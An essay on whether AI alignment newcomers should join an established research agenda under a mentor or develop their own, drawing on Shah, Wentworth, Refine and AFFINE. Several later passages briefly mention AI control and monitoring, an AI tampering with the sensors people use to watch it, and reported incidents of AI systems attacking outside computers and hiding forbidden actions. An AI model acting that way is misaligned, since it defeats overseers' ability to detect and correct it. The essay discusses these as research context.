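# Should newcomers to AI alignment join an existing research agenda or start their own?

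## Rohin Shah's advice: work under a mentor, or build your own model of the problem

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what people intend. Much of the work happens within research agendas, which are connected sets of problems and methods, with an argument for why solving those problems would help. A newcomer can join an established researcher's agenda or work out a new one.

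Beginners in a mature science rarely face this choice. Chemists share a paradigm, a common set of problems, methods and standards, which students learn while working on a supervisor's problem. Many alignment researchers call their own field preparadigmatic, meaning its members do not yet agree on the right problems, concepts or methods. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a guide from November 2025, nobody is close to knowing how to look for a solution. If that is right, newcomers may spend years on the wrong problem whether they join an agenda or start one, and those who start one may have no colleague to point out the mistake. The evidence on which option works better consists of arguments, a few small training programmes and surveys of their alumni, and there seems to be no controlled comparison.

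The choice also affects what job a newcomer does. A research lead chooses and directs projects, while a research contributor carries them out. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, leads still need some skill at execution, and contributors need some judgement about where to take a project next. Leads depend above all on research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Newcomers who join an agenda usually begin as contributors under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises their project. Those who start their own agenda have to act as leads from the first day, even if they have not had time to develop research taste.

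Rohin Shah heads the Google DeepMind team working on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research.

### Alice and Bob

People in the field have long argued about whether to defer to experts, accepting their conclusions without working through the reasons, or to rely on an inside view, their own detailed model of a problem. They mostly argue about which leads to true beliefs more often. Shah (2021) takes no side on that question in *FAQ*, a page of career advice for alignment researchers. He writes that research is meant to extend what people know, which is a different aim from holding correct opinions, and that it requires a detailed inside view.

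In Shah's example, Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an alignment expert he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. She answers, "Probably robustness of neural networks." (Robustness is roughly a network's ability to keep behaving well on inputs unlike the ones it learned from.) If Alice is any good, she has a detailed model of how alignment could fail and a sketch of solutions that might prevent it, but her answer reduces all of that to one word, so Bob doesn't learn the model behind it.

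If Bob starts a robustness project the next morning, Shah expects him to improve robustness along a different axis from the one Alice meant, making the result useless for alignment. Alice's answer depended on too many constraints that Bob has never heard of. Shah would have Bob first think about how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI, and start a project only when he has a satisfying answer. Shah advises newcomers to use senior researchers to decide what to think about, but not what to believe.

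After this reflection, Bob may disagree with Alice. In the example, he decides that impact regularization (training a system to avoid large side effects) is more valuable than robustness. Shah grants that anyone betting on which of them is right should bet on Alice. But Bob is choosing a project, so his own chances of success also matter. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, because he lacks Alice's reasons, and perhaps 50% on impact regularization, because he has his own reasons. Robustness would have to be more than 50 times as valuable to be the better choice, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

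The argument does not require Bob to be right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that impact regularization is worthless and a 10% chance that it matters as much as robustness. Robustness is then worth ten times as much on average, which is still far less than 50 times. The conclusion depends on the gap between 1% and 50%, and those numbers are Shah's guesses, chosen to illustrate the decision. Nobody has measured how much worse people do on topics they have taken on trust.

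### Borrowing a topic and joining an agenda

In an exchange with Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), Shah said he should probably add another option to the example. Bob could carry out Alice's agenda if she were around to mentor him, which would probably have more direct impact than either robustness or impact regularization alone.

He didn't put a number on this, but his figures can be used to calculate how much the mentoring would have to help. Suppose robustness is worth twice as much as Bob's own topic. Bob has a 50% chance of success on his own topic, so Alice's mentoring must raise his chance on robustness from 1% to above 25% for joining her to be the better choice. If robustness is worth ten times as much, a chance above 5% is enough. The less Bob trusts his own choice of topic, the smaller the improvement he needs from mentoring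 to justify joining Alice.

Bob works on robustness whether he borrows the topic or joins Alice's agenda. If he only borrows the topic, he has to guess its purpose, whereas if he joins, Alice can tell him in the second week that he is improving the wrong kind of robustness. Her model of the problem stays in her head, but she uses it to guide the many small decisions he brings to her.

Shah drew this distinction explicitly in a discussion of advice from Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a doctorate in AI governance and had spent about two and a half years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shevlane told early researchers that 80–100% of their project ideas are bad, and that they should write down at least ten and ask someone senior to pick the best. He also told them to go where there is supervision and to fit into an established paradigm by extending existing work. He thought an attempt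 at something paradigm-shifting would most likely fail because beginners know too little. Shah agreed, and thought the advice also held for technical alignment work. One reader found this odd, since Bob in the FAQ does well by going against the expert. Shah replied that the main difference was how much time the experts give. Alice has about five minutes for Bob, whereas the senior people in Shevlane's account together spend at least several hours on feedback. Shah said he would disagree with taking a project idea from a senior person and then working on it without that person's continuing feedback.

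Shah does recommend deference when a researcher has a supervisor. In the FAQ, he advises junior researchers to generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects, and to act more on their own convictions over the years. He has very rarely seen a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but has seen it more often from the fourth year on. He advises against taking a topic from an expert and pursuing it alone.

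Shah guessed that over 95% of the students who arrive at Berkeley for a doctorate in AI, a very selective programme, have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense, because they don't know the existing work, have misread the goal of the field, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience. The 50% in the example therefore applies to Bob only if he has already done a good deal of thinking. For someone who has just arrived, 5% might be closer, and then a topic twice as valuable would be the better choice if its chance of success under a mentor were more than 2.5%.

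### Does a newcomer need an inside view?

Nanda had argued that people overrate inside views, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote that nobody can work out the whole case from first principles, and that trying to makes many people miserable. When Shah asked how many, Nanda guessed perhaps 40% of those who try, but warned that the people he hears from are not a representative sample. He knew researchers who did great safety work without an inside view. He thought inside views form naturally, and much better while a person is trying to contribute than during months alone in a room.

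Shah argued that the reason to form an inside view is that it makes for better research, whereas Nanda had treated truer beliefs as the obvious reason. Shah knew of people without inside views who worked on projects under mentors who had them, but he could not immediately think of anyone who had done great safety work independently without one.

Shah and Nanda described forming their views in different ways. Shah said he formed his by "locking myself in my room for months and meditating on safety". He read other people's writing and talked with other junior graduate students in Berkeley, and his research at the time was mostly irrelevant to forming them. Nanda finds that kind of isolation hard and exhausting, and learned by spending time among people with different agendas. He conceded that his advice might not generalise, and the same is true of Shah's.

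Shah also argued that working on learning from human feedback teaches someone about that topic, but doesn't give them an overall view of how advanced AI might go wrong and what would prevent it, because nobody can run experiments on AGI yet. That view has to come from reading and thinking. If he is right, a contributor can spend years on an agenda, become very good at it, and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

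By the end they mostly agreed. Nanda explained that he had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building. He agreed that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, but building one on the job or during a doctorate, while doing research under a mentor, seemed fine to him. Shah agreed that deferring to others on which domain to choose, then building an inside view of only that domain, is "a pretty reasonable strategy". Both would let a beginner start work under a mentor without a complete picture of the problem, but neither would advise independent research without one.

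### Whether joining an agenda produces people who can lead one

Two years after the FAQ, Shah discussed the field's needs in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that conceptual research, which relies on argument with little or no experiment, "is fraught". In his view, most conceptual arguments should shift a listener's opinion only a tiny bit, because there are probably counterarguments that nobody has thought of yet, although a few do have "real teeth". Some researchers hope to find a core idea that would make alignment feasible at all. Shah did not expect them to find anything crucial, and allowed that they might not expect to either and simply see nothing better to try. This counts against starting a conceptual agenda. It counts less against a newcomer with an empirical idea, since Shah also said that outsiders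 could use openly available models to do useful interpretability work or search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

In the same interview he said that progress on methods is hard to scale because it needs people with strong research intuitions who can direct others while the plan keeps changing. He said the bottleneck was "people who could lead research projects or build a team". This raises a difficulty for his advice, because if the field lacks leads and most newcomers start by carrying out someone else's projects, the leads have to come from among those newcomers.

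*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* says that the most important thing for becoming a good research lead is mentorship from a great researcher, together with the chance to practise research. It considers pursuing your own ideas early risky, partly because that usually means getting less mentorship. The guide also warns people who hope to become leads by way of an engineering job that such a job leaves less time for research than a doctorate does. *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd* puts the typical time to become a lead at about five years, which makes the training look less worthwhile to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner.

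Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who has supervised many outside collaborators, said in the interview *How I select alignment research projects* that some people who worked with him came to disagree with his way of doing research and went in their own direction. He thought that working within one person's worldview had helped them form their own. His account is plausible, but it is based on a handful of people he happens to remember.

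Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, fears the opposite. In the discussion of Shevlane's advice, Shah had favoured deferring to experts for about three years and then trusting one's own intuitions. Kulveit replied that the danger is that three years are enough to retrain most people's intuitions. Students who care about a question with no experts, he said, drift to a neighbouring question that someone can supervise, and learn to find it interesting. He thought that taking direction from senior researchers suits fields that divide neatly into sub-problems, but not preparadigmatic ones. Some of the best work by young alignment researchers seemed to him to come from curiosity and a disregard for authority, and he gave as examples John Wentworth's posts and the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers (trained systems that carry out an optimisation of their own, possibly towards a different goal).

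Shah disputed the paper as a counterexample because, as he understood it, its junior authors had talked a great deal with established researchers while writing it. He accepted Wentworth as a good counterexample if Wentworth really was a junior researcher at the time, which Shah did not know. He called students losing their question a possible risk, though he could not imagine it happening to him. He would still bet against any particular junior researcher's intuition. That bet may well be sound, but a field can still gain from a few beginners who ignore their seniors, even when each of them would individually have done better to listen. Kulveit guessed that about a fifth of the students at a selective summer programme he knew had generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year of university. His guess is hard to reconcile with Shah's 95%, which is an equally informal estimate.

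The needs of Shah's own team have changed since 2023. When Wiblin interviewed him again in December 2025, he said that his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do. The hard part was getting safety measures into Gemini, Google's main AI model, without breaking one of the hundred or so other things the model has to do well. So for the past year or two, he had needed people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Research taste still mattered, he said, but software engineering mattered more than before. Newcomers who want to join such a team therefore have more reason than in 2023 to learn to carry out known ideas well.

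One company's hiring needs are a poor guide to what the whole field lacks, though, and the same interview contains evidence for the other side. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be working against its users. Shah's team had always meant to monitor its models. It took from Redwood a set of concepts, above all the distinction between trusted and untrusted models, and a way to evaluate how well a monitoring scheme works. His team was implementing an agenda that others had to invent first, although those who invented it were not beginners.

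### If the existing agendas look unpromising

Shah's advice to work under a mentor assumes that the mentor's agenda is worth carrying out. Perez said explicitly that his own method relies on the same assumption. He often starts with a quick experiment that looks promising and works out afterwards what problem it might help with. In the interview, he said that junior researchers will probably do less well with this approach unless a mentor supplies the direction. In the discussion that followed, he added that he likes the approach partly because he thinks some existing agendas are at least somewhat promising and have too few people working on them. A newcomer who executes well can sometimes double the amount of good work on such an agenda. He said "this is the wrong approach" for anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising or thinks they already get more work than they deserve.

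Perez traced part of the disagreement to whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. Shah's calculation doesn't settle this, because it takes the value of Alice's topic as given. If her agenda is worthless, a project on it will be too, however good the mentoring, and a newcomer with even a slim chance of finding a better agenda should try. Wentworth, who believes that the field needs new ways of framing the problem, starts from this case.

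## John Wentworth's advice: choose your own problem, then attack your own plan

John Wentworth works on alignment and the theory of agency, roughly the study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. He has no employer and no graduate degree. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried various things for a year, and got his first research grant in late 2019. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) explains how others could do the same.

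Wentworth uses "independent" to describe researchers who are self-employed, choose their own problem and have no template to follow. He argues that alignment suits this kind of work because the technology researchers want to make safe does not exist yet, and they lack both answers and the right frames (the basic ways of posing the problem). He is fairly sure that the current frames are inadequate, so finding better ones is a central part of the job. He concludes that the field needs people who are not committed to the strategies of senior researchers and established organisations. This argument does not show how likely any one newcomer is to meet that need.

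Wentworth admits that this freedom has a drawback, which he illustrates with a passage from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Before Newton, Kuhn wrote, each author on optics had to rebuild the field from its foundations. Authors could choose their experiments freely, but they wrote as much to argue with rival schools as to describe nature. Wentworth expects alignment researchers to similarly spend a lot of effort explaining why they chose a problem and why their tools might work on it. Without that explanation, nobody will fund the work or engage with it. People who join an agenda can mostly borrow the explanation from their mentor.

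### Hamming's questions

Wentworth says the most common mistake among newcomers is to have no model of the main obstacles to alignment, or of how their own work would help remove them. His remedy comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who would ask chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, then ask a week or so later which important problems they were working on. Wentworth wants newcomers to ask themselves what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them, and Shah asks much the same of Bob.

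Wentworth advises people to find an approach by using knowledge that others in the field lack. He quotes Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who observed that most people looking for an untried direction pick the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried. Wentworth has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He says people whose tools are programming and some machine learning should still write up their ideas, but shouldn't be surprised if someone else has already had them.

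The guide is for a narrower group than its title suggests, mostly people who already have the technical skills, roughly at graduate level, with or without a doctorate. Wentworth assumes that they would enjoy setting their own direction and want to make more than minor contributions. He mentions mentorship and jobs at research organisations as other ways in, but does not discuss them further. He offers school and university students a study guide and suggests a summer project. The guide contains little argument that a first-year student with no research experience, the person Shah usually has in mind, should not find a mentor.

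Steven Byrnes, another independent researcher, described a humbler route in a comment on the guide. He took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, hoping to eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas turned out to be bad, so he developed different ones and blogged about them in his free time for about a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth considered the best grantmaker for this kind of work, turned him down. His application circulated anyway, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. Wentworth cites this as evidence that people can enter the field without clear answers to Hamming's questions. Byrnes chose his own problems, but he did not depend on research for his income while his first ideas were failing.

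### The same few bad ideas

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth (2022) argues that bad first ideas are normal. He is responding to people who would fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research. They reason, as venture capitalists do, that a few projects will produce most of the value and nobody can tell in advance which, so funders should back many unrelated ones. Wentworth replies that newcomers' projects are not unrelated. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. That AI might interpret another model's internals, look for problems in that model's plans, or help people design an aligned system. Newcomers with a more theoretical bent tend to reinvent methods for machines to infer what people want from their behaviour, as Wentworth himself did.

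Wentworth's impression, based on what he calls very limited data, is that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. That roughly fits Shah's experience of how slowly doctoral students develop good research intuitions, but Shah would have newcomers spend the time carrying out projects under a mentor. Wentworth thinks they mature by looking for problems in their own plans, and mature more slowly if they work on the details of one approach without asking whether it is the right one.

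He guessed, without data, that progress was slower at Redwood Research and OpenAI, which concentrated on specific agendas, than at Conjecture or DeepMind, where people held a wider variety of views. Redwood later produced the work on AI control that Shah found so useful. That is some evidence for concentrating on one agenda, but only weak evidence about how fast the newcomers there matured.

Wentworth recommends several ways to attack a plan. In the builder/breaker exercise, one person proposes a plan, another describes a situation in which it would fail, and the first person repairs or replaces the plan. The Alignment Game Tree is a group version in which people list strategies, then ways each could fail, then possible fixes. Having a second or third plan also helps, because people find it hard to attack their only one.

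In the summer of 2022 he used such methods to teach about a dozen people at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Besides the game tree, they spent two days on "train a shoulder John", in which they learned to predict his objections, and a third day learning to predict those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. They also argued in teams, and most of them changed problem or strategy several times. Wentworth tentatively thought the summer saved the median participant about three of the five years.

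Wentworth had no comparison group, and he was judging his own teaching. He thought the participants' project ideas were about as good as those of people three years further along, but the participants had just spent two days learning which ideas he would reject.

Jan Kulveit, who is also wary of long deference to a mentor, saw a similar danger in the exercise. He suspected that people's imagined versions of Yudkowsky had done alignment research more harm than good, by pushing them to think in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth answered that he had presented the exercise as modelling a particular person so that participants would keep his views separate from their own. When he later disagreed with participants, they sometimes told him that the "John model" had predicted it, which implied that they had considered his objection and rejected it.

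Another commenter, Radford Neal, pointed out that the standard objection to an idea may be wrong, and that a newcomer is less likely to notice this when the objection comes from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth replied that he gives the people he mentors very little feedback on the content of their ideas, so that they don't get used to deferring to him. He prefers that peers attack each other's plans. Shah's case for mentoring depends on frequent correction, which makes sense if Alice's model of the problem is good, but Wentworth doubts that anyone's model is good enough yet.

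### What shared ideas cost

A made-up example shows why it matters that newcomers think alike. Suppose forty newcomers have forty different ideas, each with an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 55% (1 − 0.98^40). If thirty of the forty instead share one idea, in line with Wentworth's 75%, there are only eleven distinct ideas, and the chance falls to about 20%. Thirty people would presumably do better with an idea than one person would, but they would have to raise its chance of success from 2% to about 45% to make up the difference.

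The example assumes that the shared idea succeeds or fails as a whole. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, disputed this in a reply to Wentworth. He didn't think the ideas were crazy or bad, although nobody yet knew how to make them work. He called them "entire research topics unto themselves". A model that criticises plans might be useful even if a model that interprets networks is not. If the thirty newcomers pursue thirty variants that succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is back to 55%.

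The variants probably do have something in common, though. Suppose they can work only if people can check what the helper AI produces. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each variant has a 4% chance of success when it is, then each still has a 2% chance overall, and the forty newcomers have about a 47% chance of at least one success. If the assumption has only a 10% chance of being true, and each variant has a 20% chance of success when it is, each still has a 2% chance overall, but the newcomers' chance of at least one success falls to about 26%. So how much thinking alike lowers that chance depends on how likely the variants are to fail together, which can't be worked out by counting them.

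One reader objected that bad first ideas are no reason to refuse newcomers funding, since newcomers may improve faster if they can work full time. Wentworth largely agreed. He wanted funders to pay for newcomers' development deliberately, instead of paying for a first project and hoping they would improve while doing it.

### Wentworth's view in 2024

Wentworth later became much less hopeful about training. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) called his hope that the field would acquire a paradigm and speed up "basically dead". He thinks most researchers choose problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He partly blames selection. One beginner might spend months on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), correctly see that she is getting nowhere, and move to governance.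 Another might pick an easier topic, get modest results, and carry on with funders' support. Over time the field fills with people who chose easier topics, whether or not those topics matter.

In 2022 Wentworth suggested counting how often newcomers changed projects as a sign of progress, but in the 2024 example, the beginner who judges her plan honestly leaves the field. Attacking a plan helps only if the person can find a better one, and Wentworth now thinks this takes about the technical ability of a physics postdoc. He tried to train people without that ability and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

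Wentworth largely assumes the claim about easy problems in that essay, and most of the researchers he describes would reject it. A reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* sympathised with much of the criticism but accused him of dismissing imperfect work because it falls short of an ideal (the nirvana fallacy).

### The most common bad idea in 2026

In the 2022 discussion, Quintin Pope complained that alignment researchers dismiss ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons, because it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments. Wentworth replied that nobody will prove an idea hopeless in a preparadigmatic field. He said that most people should drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, and perhaps one or two should keep at it. By 2026, researchers had run experiments on the idea he had put at the top of his list.

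Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains varied a lot. According to the paper's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception but only 26% for sycophancy.

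For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. They also started thirty new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

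Two other results come closer to the problem of aligning systems more capable than their supervisors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This training closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents closed 97% of the gap in a test where a strong model learns from a weaker one.

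Training AI to help align AI therefore works for failures that people can measure, and Hubinger's description of it as a research topic has held up better than Wentworth's label. An agent also cost only about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

The agents also chose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Variety made no visible difference to their scores. If a test takes half an hour, researchers can start from a common idea and improve it step by step, but variety matters more when nobody can tell which ideas are working.

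Wentworth worries about that second situation. His 2024 essay gives the example of an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to watch it. In extreme cases, people can't detect the problem. They then can't correct it by trial and error, and agents have no trustworthy score to improve. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to measurable failures and list failures without benchmarks as an open problem.

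Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. In the forum version of the paper, they warn that uncertainties about separate findings will be correlated, because agents share weights and training data and human researchers share biases. People who treat those findings as independent will be too confident. A funder who counted thirty newcomers with the same idea as thirty separate bets would make the same mistake. None of this proves Wentworth right about far more capable systems, and the experiments can't settle the question because they need failures that people already know how to score.

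The evidence from interpretability is more mixed. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's reasons include real incidents in which AI systems attacked outside computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic's team is not choosing its problems merely because they are easy, though Wentworth could add both teams to the groups he criticises for that. A newcomer who joined either team to reverse-engineer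 networks would have seen its agenda change within a few years, and would still have had to judge whether it was the right one.

The experiments with agents also affect what a newcomer should learn. Testing training methods against an existing benchmark is a natural first project under a mentor, and agents can now do much of it. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks and to refine the methods that agents find. If so, newcomers will need to judge earlier in their careers which problems matter. That supports Wentworth's emphasis on choosing problems, though the same results count against his verdict on the most popular problem.

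### Deferring as little as possible

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen goes further than Wentworth. He spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of alignment, and he wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* for people who want to attempt it. He assumes that newcomers already defer to others on many important questions without noticing, and he advises them to find out where and gradually start investigating for themselves. He is most concerned about background assumptions, because these determine what a person investigates. He writes that people can go years without questioning one, and by then they have built a research career on it.

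Wentworth says newcomers should still study what their predecessors have learned, while continuing to doubt the conclusions. He also warns against questioning the easiest assumption, for instance by asking "alignment to what?", as a way to avoid hearing what an experienced person is trying to explain.

Like Wentworth, he recommends builder/breaker, and suggests that people do five or ten times as much of it as they otherwise would. He says beginners should practise on complete proposals for safe AGI, because someone who examines only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another part of the plan. He advises mentors to keep their guidance firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied attempts instead of telling the climber where to put a foot.

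Benson-Tilsen warns that the problems he considers most important are hard to explain to outsiders, so people who work on them will on average get less funding and mentorship, and fewer jobs and collaborators. He suggests doing some more conventional work alongside them, and says it is fine to decide that the sacrifice is too great. He doesn't particularly urge anyone to try, since he thinks it more important to stop research that makes AI more capable. He offers the advice without evidence, and says he does not know whether his own mentoring succeeded. Less mentorship also means less of the continuing feedback that Shah considers essential for a beginner, so a newcomer who follows Benson-Tilsen's advice takes on a harder problem with less help.

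Another risk is that people trained to find flaws will mostly find them in other people's work. One researcher who posts on the same forum says preparadigmatic research can either show what is wrong with someone else's paradigm or propose a useful new one. He thinks nearly all the published work in the style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, does the first, because online discussion rewards criticism more. After about twenty such posts, he says, a reader can predict how the next will go. The writers on optics whom Kuhn describes also spent much of their effort on rival schools. Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen both tell newcomers to attack their own plans, which at least requires them to have one. But a newcomer can still become very good at builder/breaker without ever building anything that survives.

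## Refine and AFFINE: two programmes meant to produce new approaches

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran Refine, a three-month programme for people who hoped to work out their own alignment agendas. Adam Shimi, who led it, wanted more researchers like Wentworth, each with an agenda radically different from the established ones.

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, published that July, Shimi argued that no current approach looked like a full solution. He thought the history of science favoured attacking a hard problem from many angles over waiting for one genius. But the feedback and mentoring available to newcomers went mostly to a few existing directions. People who started alone struggled to get feedback because they usually didn't know any researchers to ask. Shimi designed Refine to give newcomers feedback without tying them to an existing agenda.

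### Refine: five people and three months

Shimi looked for very resourceful people who thought in ways unusual for the field, and chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two of them already knew alignment research well, two had thought a lot about the problem on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had turned Steven Byrnes down, paid for their stipends, travel and housing.

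Participants were to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study, then ten weeks producing ideas, getting feedback and writing. They had no supervisor with an agenda. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could see the merits and faults of almost any approach. This was a compromise between Shah's advice and Wentworth's, since the participants got regular feedback but had to find their own problems.

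A few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out a bet. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting and supporting other researchers), and the fifth wanted more skills before working on alignment directly. Shimi planned no second cohort.

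The five participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and all of them said the programme was more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants ended with a deep understanding of the problem. Other feedback was negative, and some participants had already worked in alignment before the programme.

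A score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence against the method. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 20% each, they would still produce none about a third of the time. The result is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%, which nobody should have expected. One new agenda from every ten newcomers would be an excellent result for three months' work, and a trial this small could easily fail to detect that rate.

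In a 2024 discussion of the field's talent needs, one commenter called Shimi's measure a bit harsh. He expected few genuinely new directions even if the organisers did everything right, and thought a typical success would be a variation on an existing approach. Two of the five arguably met that standard. Another commenter would have judged the programme by asking established researchers whether participants were well on the way to a promising direction. Both thought the programme was too short, though the first warned that a longer one could hold back people who would do better elsewhere.

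Shimi also counted Refine's results early. Wentworth estimates that it takes about five years to get from a first idea to plausibly useful work, so a complete beginner who joined in August 2022 would reach that point in 2027. Linsefors at least stayed in the field, since she was a mentor at AFFINE in 2026, but this doesn't show whether Refine helped anyone find an agenda.

### Why Shimi thought it failed

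Shimi mostly blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS, whose intake was more varied, also had trouble with the social sciences.

Shimi thought he should have selected more strongly for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment at once, could handle the strain of independent research, had ideas of their own and learned from their mistakes. Most of the five participants did well on these points, but each had at least one to improve. The sessions had consisted mainly of discussing two of his theoretical ideas and commenting on proposals. He now thought participants should begin with explicit exercises, a tour of existing research and an early effort to find as many holes as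 possible in models of alignment. Because the participants had lacked that grounding, he had spent much of his mentoring translating their ideas into a form relevant to the problem.

All of this is plausible, but the results of five people who went through the same programme can't show which fault mattered most, or whether fixing all of them would have been enough. Two of the remedies also work against each other. A linguist may bring an unusual idea because she doesn't know how alignment researchers usually think, and a thorough introduction to their work could make her think more like them. Shah would probably accept that risk, since he expects most ideas from people who don't know the existing work to be bad.

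### AFFINE: a month without required output

Four years later another group, AFFINE, tried a shorter programme with less direction. Its call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, offered free food and lodging at Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Thirty people took part. The funding proposal on Manifund, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, gave a minimum budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 per participant.

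AFFINE asked participants for no output, and its organisers explain why in *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026). Most training programmes require finished work within months. The organisers argue that in an unsettled field, people can reliably do this only by accepting a framing of the problem too early. They think some newcomers could do useful foundational work, but that funding and status draw them to easier sub-problems, which is Wentworth's complaint about the streetlight applied to training.

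The participants didn't believe it. They assumed that the organisers secretly wanted something, and tried to work out what it was. One attendee described a compulsory meeting halfway through the month where the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were far too focused on producing work that others could easily assess. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, stating the goal outright finally worked. The organisers told participants that they were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or anything they could make much progress on in a month.

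That instruction replaced one standard with another, since a participant who wants to please the organisers can fill a whiteboard with ambitious theory as easily as write a quick paper. The organisers admit they can't measure how freely people thought, and offer the number of whiteboards filled as a sign of success. Shimi had faced a similar problem. He considered constant judgement corrosive and planned to evaluate people only when selecting them and after the programme, but five established researchers, including Wentworth, had agreed to assess at least some of the work at the end.

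AFFINE gave up close mentoring as well, partly because good mentors are scarce and partly because the organisers think it discourages initiative. Experienced researchers, including Jan Kulveit, gave talks, workshops and individual advice, but the participants learned mostly from one another, helped by an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain. Explaining a topic is a good way to find gaps in one's own understanding, but it is less useful for finding a mistake that everyone in the room shares. A beginner with an old idea may need someone who remembers how it failed. For future seminars, the organisers plan fewer scheduled activities, but also workshops on builder/breaker and a mentor each participant can turn to.

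In a survey a month later, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. On average they were still in contact with 7.3 people they had met there. The organisers write that these numbers are really good, but also that the numbers don't matter.

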